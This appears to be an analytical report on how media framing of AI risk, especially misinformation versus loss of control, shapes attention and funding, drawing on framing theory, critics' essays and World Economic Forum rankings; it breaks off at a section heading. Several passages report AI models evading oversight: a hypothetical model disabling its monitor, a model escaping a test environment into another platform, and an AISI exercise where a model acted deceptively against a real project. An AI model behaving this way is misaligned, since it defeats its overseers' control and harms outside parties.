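# How public framing of AI risk shapes which safety problems receive funding and attention

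## Frames, agendas and the argument to be tested

Journalists, politicians, companies and campaigners frame the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for the public through which danger they name, whom they hold responsible and what they want done. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and lenders and employers already use systems that make biased decisions. Some researchers worry more about systems that nobody could correct or switch off. A good deal of news coverage and political debate has described that possibility as science fiction and presented misinformation, or some other current harm, as the real danger.

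This choice of words matters if it influences funding, laws and research, and if important safety problems are neglected as a result. Some people think this has happened. Others make the reverse complaint, that talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. Both complaints are causal claims, so evidence can count for or against them.

In this report, present harms are the damage AI already does, such as fraud, biased decisions, fake sexual images and false information. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or audio recording that passes for a real person or event. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent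 and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Loss of control and existential risk are different problems, though people often treat them as one. An AI agent that deletes a company's records and works around the engineers trying to stop it is out of control, but it does not threaten humanity's survival. A group that used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pandemic could threaten everyone's survival without any loss of control.

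Many writers instead sort AI's dangers into "near-term" and "long-term." *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, uses these labels. It describes AI as already influencing society, and human-like AI as possibly decades or centuries away, if it ever comes. The labels tie a kind of harm to a forecast, so they become outdated when the forecast does. They also mislead about timing, since biased lending could continue for fifty years and developers could lose control of a system next month. Worse, "long-term" implies that the problem can wait.

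### One model release, three stories

A label that carries a recommendation is a small example of a frame. The political scientist Robert Entman (1993) gives the standard definition in *Framing*. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A text need not do all four. Salience here means how readily an issue comes to mind or how high people rank it, not whether they agree that it is a risk.

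Suppose a company releases a model that can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio and do much of a junior programmer's work. In one safety test, the model also tried to disable the software monitoring it. Three reporters could write about different problems and remedies, and their stories could all be accurate. A reporter who leads with the voice imitation has a story about stolen savings, in which criminals and a careless company are to blame and the remedy is better checks at banks. One who leads with the programming has a story about jobs, in which employers are the ones to watch and retraining or a tax might be the remedy. One who leads with the safety test has a story about a system that resists oversight, in which the cause is a race between companies and the obvious remedy is to hold the release until the developer can show that the system stays under control.

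What reporters leave out matters as much as what they include. Entman pointed to the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news coverage presented two options, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. The coverage rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people took up the idea and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

His best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when they described it as 400 deaths.

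That is a large effect, but it does not apply directly to news about AI. Kahneman and Tversky changed the wording but kept the facts the same, whereas the three reporters above chose different facts. Their readers will also see competing stories elsewhere. Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, who already have settled ideas. Counting frames in newspapers can therefore show only what the coverage contains.

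### What coverage puts on people's minds

Agenda setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw launched the research in 1972 with a study of the 1968 presidential election. They asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day and found that the answers closely matched the previous month's news. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs later counted more than 300 published studies of the effect worldwide. Most comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's gave a correlation of +0.50 or better, where +1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

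Coverage of the model release sets the agenda if it moves AI above housing or crime on people's lists of national problems, whichever story they read. It frames the issue if readers of the fraud story conclude that the problem with AI is fraud. The two ideas overlap in what McCombs called the agenda of attributes, the ranking that coverage gives to the aspects of an issue. A Tokyo study compared newspapers' and residents' rankings of eight aspects of the global environment and found a correlation of +0.78. A study of six aspects of a planned artificial lake in Indiana found a correlation of +0.71. These studies are closer to the dispute over AI than any ranking of national issues, because the dispute is about which aspect of AI should worry people.

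The correlations between news coverage and public concern are also weak evidence. A correlation across six or eight items can be high by chance, and a real event can raise both coverage and concern without either causing the other. Laboratory experiments and panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, partly answer that objection. But the effect has limits. Saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not persuade Americans to judge how he governed by it. McCombs explained such failures by the need for orientation, which is high when a person finds a topic relevant and feels unsure about it. The newspaper agenda correlated at +0.68 with the agenda of people with a high need, compared with +0.29 for those with a low need. For television, the figures were +0.55 and +0.05. On this account, coverage of AI should most influence people who think AI affects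 them and do not understand it, and should hardly influence people who think it has nothing to do with them.

All these correlations are between news coverage and public opinion. They leave out ministers, programme officers at foundations and heads of laboratories, who have advisers and read more than front-page news.

### Problems in competition

Explaining how public attention affects budgets requires a theory of how problems compete. The usual choice is the public arenas model, which the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk published in 1988 in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. They treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems, and the people who promote them, compete in arenas that include the news media, legislatures, courts, the research community and private foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many pages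 and a legislature only so many sitting days, and members of the public have limited time, money and sympathy. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) contrasted this model with the older "natural history" view, in which a problem that reaches the news moves fairly quickly through set stages towards resolution or demise.

Hilgartner and Bosk held that the attention a problem gets depends largely on its drama, its novelty, its fit with the surrounding culture and politics, and the routines of the organisations running each arena, rather than on its severity alone. A problem can disappear from discussion even when conditions are as bad as before. Geels and Penna, quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, summarised the resulting hierarchy: a few celebrity problems at the top, a larger group that professionals and activists keep alive, and a majority on the margins.

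Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned part of the model into arithmetic. Let v be an item's share of attention now and u its share a moment ago. Its potential share at the next step is

p = v + α(v − u) + ε

where α measures how strongly people and platforms reward whatever is already rising, and ε is a random push that stands in for drama, culture and everything else. The model then sets any negative value to zero and divides each p by the sum of them all, so that the shares always add up to 100 percent.

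In an example with AI risks, fraud holds a steady 50 percent of attention, jobs 30 percent and loss of control 20 percent. A dramatic case then pushes fraud up to 70. Rescaling the new total of 120 to 100 gives fraud 58 percent, jobs 25 percent and loss of control 17 percent. If α is 1 and nothing else happens, loss of control falls to 13 percent at the next step, even though nobody has refuted anything about it.

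But the model guarantees that result by dividing by the total, which assumes a fixed sum. Castaldo and colleagues called it a "toy model" meant to clarify an idea, and didn't claim that it describes real media accurately. Researchers are still testing whether attention is finite in this sense, recently on the social network Bluesky in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026). The model is also difficult to apply to AI because carrying capacity limits all public problems taken together, so a fraud story may displace a story about hospitals and leave attention to loss of control unchanged. It might even increase that attention, since Hilgartner and Bosk also described feedback between arenas that makes problems grow, and a reader who starts with deepfakes may go on to read about other AI risks. Castaldo and colleagues left those links between arenas out of their version,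 but any account of how headlines affect a foundation's budget has to include them.

### The neglect argument and its mirror image

With these pieces in place, the complaint that public framing leaves important AI safety problems underfunded (the neglect argument, for short) has five premises:

1. Coverage treats loss-of-control scenarios as science fiction and puts misinformation and similar harms first.
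2. Coverage shapes what the public and officials think important.
3. Attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of attention to another.
4. Philanthropists, governments and researchers follow that attention.
5. The problems that lose out deserve more than they get.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance of being true, and thinks they are independent, should give all five together about a one in three chance. The last premise differs from the others because it is a judgement about neglectedness, meaning how little work or money a problem receives relative to its importance and to what more work could achieve. A problem that receives very little is not neglected in this sense if nobody knows what to do with more. A problem can also be badly neglected for reasons unrelated to the press, such as a shortage of people able to do the research.

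According to the opposing distraction argument, coverage dwells on rogue machines and extinction, the public and officials adopt its priorities, and money and laws follow, at the expense of people suffering present harms. The Royal Society made a version of this argument in the 2018 report, warning that too much emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robots could draw attention away from biased decisions, threats to privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal raised a similar concern in *Scary Robots* (2019), that picturing AI as a robot might turn the public's attention towards killer machines and away from algorithmic bias.

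The two camps disagree about what coverage contains and which problems deserve more funding and attention, but both assume that coverage sets priorities, that gains for one AI risk cause losses for another, and that money follows attention. Anyone who accepts these assumptions in one camp's argument must, to be consistent, accept them in the other's. The second assumption is called crowding out, and each camp believes its own problem is the one losing. Both arguments fail if coverage barely influences officials, if attention to fraud and attention to loss of control rise together, or if funders deliberately look for problems that newspapers ignore.

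Even their opposed descriptions of coverage can both be true. The Royal Society noted that many British news outlets illustrate discussions of AI safety with a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot of the film series. Such a picture makes loss of control prominent on the page while marking it as fiction.

### An early official version

The Royal Society and Leverhulme report matters because it was an early statement by a distinguished institution that stories about AI could affect funding. Exaggerated hopes and fears, the Society wrote, may make public debate less well informed, "with potentially significant consequences for AI research, funding, regulation and reception". The report drew on four workshops held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 participants from fields including AI research, literary studies, history, journalism and politics.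 The Society said that it was not a systematic review.

The report includes some evidence about what stories contain. One speaker had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. For the effects of stories, the report draws mainly on practitioners' recollections of earlier technologies. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing the promise decades later as an example of hype. The report says the disappointment had "implications" for public and private investment, but gives no investment figures. Some participants also recalled that fear of nuclear disaster had partly helped, because it made people in the field build safety into their work. If they were right, a frightening story can lead to more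 safety work, which complicates any simple warning against exaggerated fears.

In two sentences on research funding, the Society said that hype can steer a disproportionate amount of money into a field that is prominent in popular stories, at the expense of other fields. It named no field or grant. The claim was conjecture by well-placed people, appropriately hedged with "may" and "potentially". On regulation, the Society proposed that policymakers either respond to stories because the public does or absorb the stories themselves. Both are plausible, but the passage cites no law that came about in either way. The Society also asked for studies tracking how media coverage relates to public perception and policy, and noted that existing work on coverage looked only at the *New York Times*.

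A year later, Cave and Dihal, who had both worked on the project, dropped the hedges. They wrote with Coughlan that how the public hears about and perceives AI "will critically influence" its adoption and use, and cited the 2018 report in support. Their study asked 1,078 people in Britain which stories about AI they had heard and how they felt about them, so it could not test that claim. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, a page on the project's impact, credits the project with alerting policymakers to the importance of narratives for regulation. The page mentions work with Boeing and UNESCO but no change to a budget or law.

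## What critics mean when they call AI risk science fiction

The Royal Society feared in 2018 that exaggerated stories about AI would distort public debate. Other critics say the danger itself is fictional. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx wrote that AI is already harming people and that "we don't need to waste time fantasizing about science fictional scenarios".

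Critics who call loss of control or human extinction science fiction may mean that it is improbable, that it is distant, that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, that the people who talk about it gain from doing so, or only that it resembles a film. A foundation deciding whether to fund research should care a great deal about whether the scenario is improbable and hardly at all about whether it resembles a film. Critics often combine several of these claims in one paragraph, and a reader who accepts one can end up believing the rest.

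### Too improbable

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced technology, published an open letter on research priorities for reliable and beneficial AI. The letter was mild and mostly optimistic, but several news outlets treated it as a call to protect humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quoted Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter. Selman complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), which he and his colleagues did not consider a big worry.

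Selman would not rule out superintelligence, but he doubted it because the theory of computation shows that some tasks are possible in principle and infeasible in practice. If a problem's difficulty doubles with every added variable, then doubling the computing power only makes room for one more variable. He thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected barriers that might be fundamental. That was a reasonable guess in 2015 and specific enough to test, but it was wrong. AI systems now program and do mathematics at the level of strong professionals.

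The Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote *No need to wait for the future* in May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had begun warning about the technology he helped to create. They urged readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They said we are not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, if such machines are possible at all, but gave no reason for thinking so. The rest of their piece describes present harms, including recruitment software that favours men and a medium-sized data centre that uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day. Those harms could be as bad as they said whether or not anyone ever builds a superhuman machine.

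In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in February 2024, Alex Hanna, a researcher on the social effects of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender argued that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason, like an enormous Magic 8 Ball. They dismissed much of the evidence to the contrary as junk science from corporate laboratories. That complaint was fair for GPT-4, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the model could solve problems absent from its training data but would not describe the data, so nobody could check. The complaint no longer holds for AI in general, because models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the proofs could not have been in their training data. A lack of understanding also doesn't make AI harmless. A program that breaks into a bank's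 computers can empty the accounts without understanding money.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made a version of this criticism that is easier to test. He argued that the case for extinction depends on a chain of developments, and that nobody had observed any of the phenomena it requires. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. For that to change, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Steady progress on those abilities counts against the claim that loss of control is improbable, while a long stall despite heavy investment would support it.

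In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from about 2023, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compared it to a long series of failed predictions of disaster. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine. In the early 1970s writers said the earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Covid-19 killed seven million in three years.

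Experts' record of false alarms is a good reason to discount their confidence, but Lewis listed only the failures. Estimating how often such warnings come true would require counting the ones that did. A disease that killed seven million people is also poor evidence that warnings about pandemics are empty. Extinction poses a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of it.

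Lewis also had a different aim from most people who use the label. Mittelstadt and Wachter dismissed the risk of extinction to direct attention to present harms, as did Hanna and Bender. Lewis thought fear of AI-created unemployment was another false alarm and worried that rules for responsible AI would stifle economies if they became law.

### Too early to worry

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that this danger is too distant to rank so high. The essay argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It noted that the world was still in a pandemic, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely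 begun. It added that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments.

The challenge to the executives is sharp, but it leaves out a position between imminent and remote danger. A signatory might have expected the danger in ten years and believed that a company that quit would leave the work to less careful rivals, though that is also a very comfortable belief for the head of an AI company. The people now giving the loudest warnings do not describe a remote danger either. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic drew wide news coverage in September 2026, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

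Whether it is too early to act depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is. Suppose loss of control is 20 years away and the research needed to prevent it takes 15. Researchers who wait ten years to begin will finish five years late. Someone who argues for waiting because the danger is distant therefore has to show that the work is quick or that a later start would make it much cheaper. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* took a middle position in 2025, recommending that, given present conditions and limited resources, policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while making sure they understand the existential one.

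The view that nobody can do anything useful yet also goes back to the 2015 letter. Selman thought "a few people" should try to define the problem of superintelligence, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Popular Science added that until they had shown the disaster was feasible in principle, there was nothing to safeguard against. The magazine then appended an update reporting that Elon Musk had committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial, which the Future of Life Institute would distribute as grants. The writer also admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence. The funding showed that some people thought there was already work to do, though not that the work would succeed.

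In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, published in *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what people are supposed to do about it. A warning without advice is frustrating and flawed, but it doesn't show whether a remedy exists. Axios mentioned a report by RAND, an American research organisation, with nine strategies for reducing the risk, as well as research on safeguards that could stop rogue agents. Some of the useful work may not require agreement about the future. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023 that addressing AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. The pessimists would have evidence for their view if years of well-funded research produced no method that could stop a misbehaving system outside the laboratory.

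### Good for the people who tell it

In June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop and control AI, which helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves out other communities. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

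Both reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, and both could be correct even if the danger were large. *Nature* gave no example of a regulation that had failed because of such talk. The editorial's claim that the danger is unreal rests on the word "actual" in its closing lines, which contrast "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". The journal had taken a different view in 2016, when it defended the concerns of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as legitimate after an American think tank mocked the two men with a "Luddite award", according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*.

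*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) called the new editorial irresponsible. It described as absurd the assumption that people cannot worry about two things at once, though that remark does not settle whether attention to one risk in fact reduces attention to the other. Its main argument was that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals, for example, run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is so much worse than running an unnecessary test.

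Price and Connelly illustrated this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after NASA officials objected to engineers' advice to delay the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly proposed commercial aviation's rate, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people is still an average of 800 deaths. The comparison is loose, because flights happen every day and nobody has said what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. But the figures AI researchers quote are so much higher than one in ten million that this hardly matters.

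On its own, however, the rule would require people to take seriously every story with a bad enough ending. The story must also be credible, and Price and Connelly relied on expert testimony to show that it was. They acknowledged that the Challenger engineers were warning about a system they had designed themselves, while the link between experts and the danger was much less direct for AI. They also warned against rejecting messengers because their message is unwelcome, and against attacks on a whistleblower's motives that have no bearing on the advice. Both men had their own reasons to defend the subject, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director.

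In September 2026, several chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, called for AI development to slow down. Natasha Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that, whatever they believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

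Lennard's argument is stronger if the warnings grow louder whenever companies need investors or face unwelcome rules. Her article also mentioned that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against the warnings being a sales pitch, though a few days of share prices do not prove much. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Coxon insisted his own warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives express the same fear in private. The blogger Sean Goedecke pointed out that researchers have written about the danger since the mid-2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI safety, was publishing papers on it by 2008, when there was no chatbot to sell. This history is good evidence that the idea did not originate as marketing, but weaker evidence about why a chief executive repeats it now.

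The science writer Philip Ball accepted that Coxon was sincere, but in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) he objected that the press questioned Coxon too little. When CNN asked how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into another company's platform. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was his only evidence. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and nobody seemed curious about how he had reached that number.

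Ball also complained that reports of a model "going rogue" misplaced the blame. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI's engineers had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In Entman's terms, this is a dispute about cause, and it can affect whether readers come to fear machines or want rules for companies.

A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate, and that the real answer to its claims was to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities. Setting the probabilities aside concedes more than he seems to have intended. He may be right that Hubinger's figure has no proper basis, but such a figure could be too low as easily as too high. Anyone who concludes that AI will not kill us, as Ball does in his title, has to argue about the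 probabilities.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who belonged to the existential risk movement from 2009 to 2019, thinks critics who look for a profit motive have picked the wrong motive. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres argues that the leading AI companies began as attempts to realise a vision in which superintelligence remakes humanity and its successors colonise the universe, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Torres calls the beliefs behind this vision TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and faults journalists for interviewing believers without asking about these ideas.

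Torres thinks the danger is real. The companies warn that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human goals, would kill everyone. Torres expects our species to die out even if they succeed in aligning it, because they would align it with a vision in which posthumans replace us. That conclusion depends on how many people at the companies hold this vision and would act on it, which is hard to establish from essays and posts. But the article is useful for showing why people can't all be sorted into believers and sceptics, since Torres distrusts the people giving the warnings and is at least as alarmed as they are.

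Suspicion of a speaker's motives can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it does not by itself show that the danger is unreal. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent estimate of some AI catastrophe, then hears a warning from a person who would be five times as likely to give it if the danger were real as if it were not. The estimate should rise to about 21 percent. If the reader then learns that the speaker makes money from such warnings and would have given this one whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should return to 5 percent. For the warning to push the estimate below 5 percent, the reader would need a reason to think that the speaker is more likely to give it when it is false.

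### Just like the film

*The day that AI became the new villain of the movie*, a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara on 10 September 2026, remarked that we have seen a thousand television shows and films in which somebody cripples a country's power, hospitals and banks until the good guys arrive. In his CSIS essay, Lewis argued that nuclear weapons gave people a real reason to fear extinction by technology, and that films from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Dr. Strangelove* made uncontrolled science a standard plot, which audiences now apply to AI.

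Critics may well be right that the fear of AI comes from science fiction, but a belief can have a poor origin and still be true. Resemblance to fiction would count against a forecast only if the forecaster had no other grounds for it.

Many people who worry about AI reject comparisons with *The Terminator*. They often say that the film is about machines that hate humanity, while the real concern is about machines that remove people as obstacles. The pseudonymous writer skluug argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 that they should partly accept the comparison. Skynet, the film's AI system, turns on humanity because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them, and in the sequel it fights back when they try to switch it off. That is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all resist shutdown because they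 cannot achieve those goals when switched off. The comparison fits badly in other ways. The film involves time travel, which nobody expects, and Skynet is surprisingly easy to defeat for a superior intelligence. The film also leaves out gradual failures in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

skluug also thought that denying any resemblance may backfire, because people who are told the risk is nothing like the film and then hear about machines killing everyone will suspect evasion. A film might even help. skluug quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalled that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time work on asteroid detection gained political support, although a comet's recent collision with Jupiter had also been in the news.

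The cryptographer Matthew Green divided people in AI safety into those with addressable concerns about bias and those who had seen *Terminator* too many times. In spring 2023, the political scientist Daniel Drezner discussed why people draw on such films in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. People judge unfamiliar events by whatever examples come easily to mind, he argued, and most examples of new technology threatening to end the world are fictional because history offers very few. Experts draw on fiction too, as the investor Ian Hogarth did when he used *Jurassic Park* in a long warning about AI in the *Financial Times*. Drezner was surprised that such references were not more common. His explanation can account for both exaggerated fear in people who find a film convincing and complacency in people who find it silly.

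### An agent and a real software project

In July 2026, an AI model took potentially harmful actions against a real software project, without being told to, during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it could not be certain how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

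The exercise weakens the claim that AI risks are improbable, but only for the less extreme scenarios. A model pursued its task by deceptive means that, in AISI's words, had until recently been "largely theoretical", so critics can no longer say that such behaviour exists only in stories. The model acted against its operators' intentions, but they stopped it within about an hour of the alarm, so this was not a full loss of control. The episode does little to show that extinction is likely. It is closer to a problem that Selman considered perfectly reasonable to study in 2015, when he spoke of systems that might reach their goals "by something dramatically different than you could anticipate".

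AISI's test also weakens the claim that these risks lie in the distant future, to the same limited extent. It does more to weaken the claim that nothing useful can be done, because AISI identified several fixes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that the assigned task can be solved by the intended route. Ball's complaint about responsibility still stands, since AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had not specifically told the model to leave outsiders alone.

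The exercise also doesn't refute the claim that the people describing AI's dangers benefit from them. AISI exists to find this kind of behaviour, and finding some makes the institute look necessary. But the finding was also true, as GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the model's actions had broken its terms of service. A company's warnings can likewise be both convenient and true, so Lennard can be right that talk of extinction suits the chief executives even if they are right about the danger. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, from September 2026, attacked the AI companies as ruthless while accepting that AI clearly risks catastrophic harm.

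## Misinformation as the risk named instead

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI tools to businesses, and co-wrote a research paper behind the technology in today's chatbots. In October 2023, days before a British summit on AI safety, he told the *Guardian* that doomsday scenarios distract from immediate risks such as misinformation generated at scale, according to Best of AI's *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses* (2023). He accepted that existential threats deserved study but worried that they would divert politicians from more immediate harms. Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'* (2023) reported blunter criticism from him that June.

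Gomez claimed that talk of extinction crowds out other AI risks and that misinformation deserves the attention. Only evidence about coverage and budgets can settle the first claim. The second is easier to check because it was partly a forecast, made before most of the elections that people were worried about.

### Five problems under one word

In a clear case of disinformation, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

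A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline also spreads misinformation, but nobody meant to deceive and there is nobody to prosecute. Its developer can make it more accurate or stop it from answering such questions. Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots late in the 2024 American campaign, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

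Fraud has an identifiable victim and a measurable loss. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who handed over 830,000 euros after deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced her that she was in touch with the actor Brad Pitt. Banks can block payments like hers, and platforms can remove networks of scammers, without anyone having to decide what is true in politics.

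Fake sexual images harm the people they depict even when nobody believes them. During Britain's 2024 election campaign, people made deepfake pornography of women politicians, many of whom said it distressed them. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to Parliament in January 2025, Stockwell warned that further cases could discourage women from standing for office. A "made with AI" label might keep a fake campaign video from misleading voters, but it does not prevent this kind of harm.

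A chatbot could change a voter's mind using only accurate statements chosen to favour one side, and neither a fact-checker nor a deepfake detector would find anything wrong. The concern in such a case is who chose the side and how many people the chatbot talks to.

People often use "misinformation" to mean several problems at once. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* defined the risk as persistent false information, "deliberate or otherwise", that spreads widely and shifts public opinion towards distrust of facts and authority. This definition is broad but coherent. However, the report's chapter on false information also covers deepfake pornography and stock-market manipulation, neither of which depends on shifting public opinion.

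### From sixteenth place to first

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, based its 2024 rankings on a survey of 1,490 experts, about half of them from the private sector. They answered between 4 September and 9 October 2023, before Gomez spoke to the *Guardian*, so he was voicing a view that was already common. The experts rated the likely severity of 34 risks. Misinformation and disinformation, listed as one risk, rose 15 places in a year to be ranked as the most severe risk over the next two years, while "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th.

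The pattern barely changed in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

| Report | Misinformation, two years | AI outcomes, two years | Misinformation, ten years | AI outcomes, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1st | 29th | 5th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 31st | 5th | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 30th | 4th | 5th |

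Misinformation and AI's other dangers are at least 28 places apart in the two-year ranking but adjacent in the ten-year one. The experts evidently thought the other dangers would come later, not that they were trivial or imaginary, which is the "too early to worry" view rather than the "too improbable" one.

The ranks also don't show how severe respondents thought each risk was. In the 2024 report, misinformation ranked first with an average severity of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate Forum survey asked more than 11,000 business leaders about threats to their own countries. Misinformation ranked first in India but 6th in the United States, 11th in Britain and 22nd in South Africa, all of which had elections approaching.

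The AI item also does not measure concern about loss of control, since its name covers any harm from AI. In 2026 the World Economic Forum suggested that respondents might see AI's risks as distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If respondents counted some of AI's harms under misinformation, the gap is partly a result of how the list divides risks. The AI item ranked in the top ten on a separate question, about which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, but only 4 percent of respondents chose it.

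News reports tied the ranking more closely to AI than the survey had. The two-year item didn't mention AI, but a separate question about crises in 2024 did. Respondents to that question could choose up to five crises, and 53 percent chose AI-generated misinformation, behind extreme weather at 66 percent. Chan wrote for the Associated Press, in *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*, that false information "supercharged" by AI was the top threat. The Forum had encouraged this reading when its report blamed easy-to-use AI models for an "explosion" in falsified information.

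### The elections of 2024

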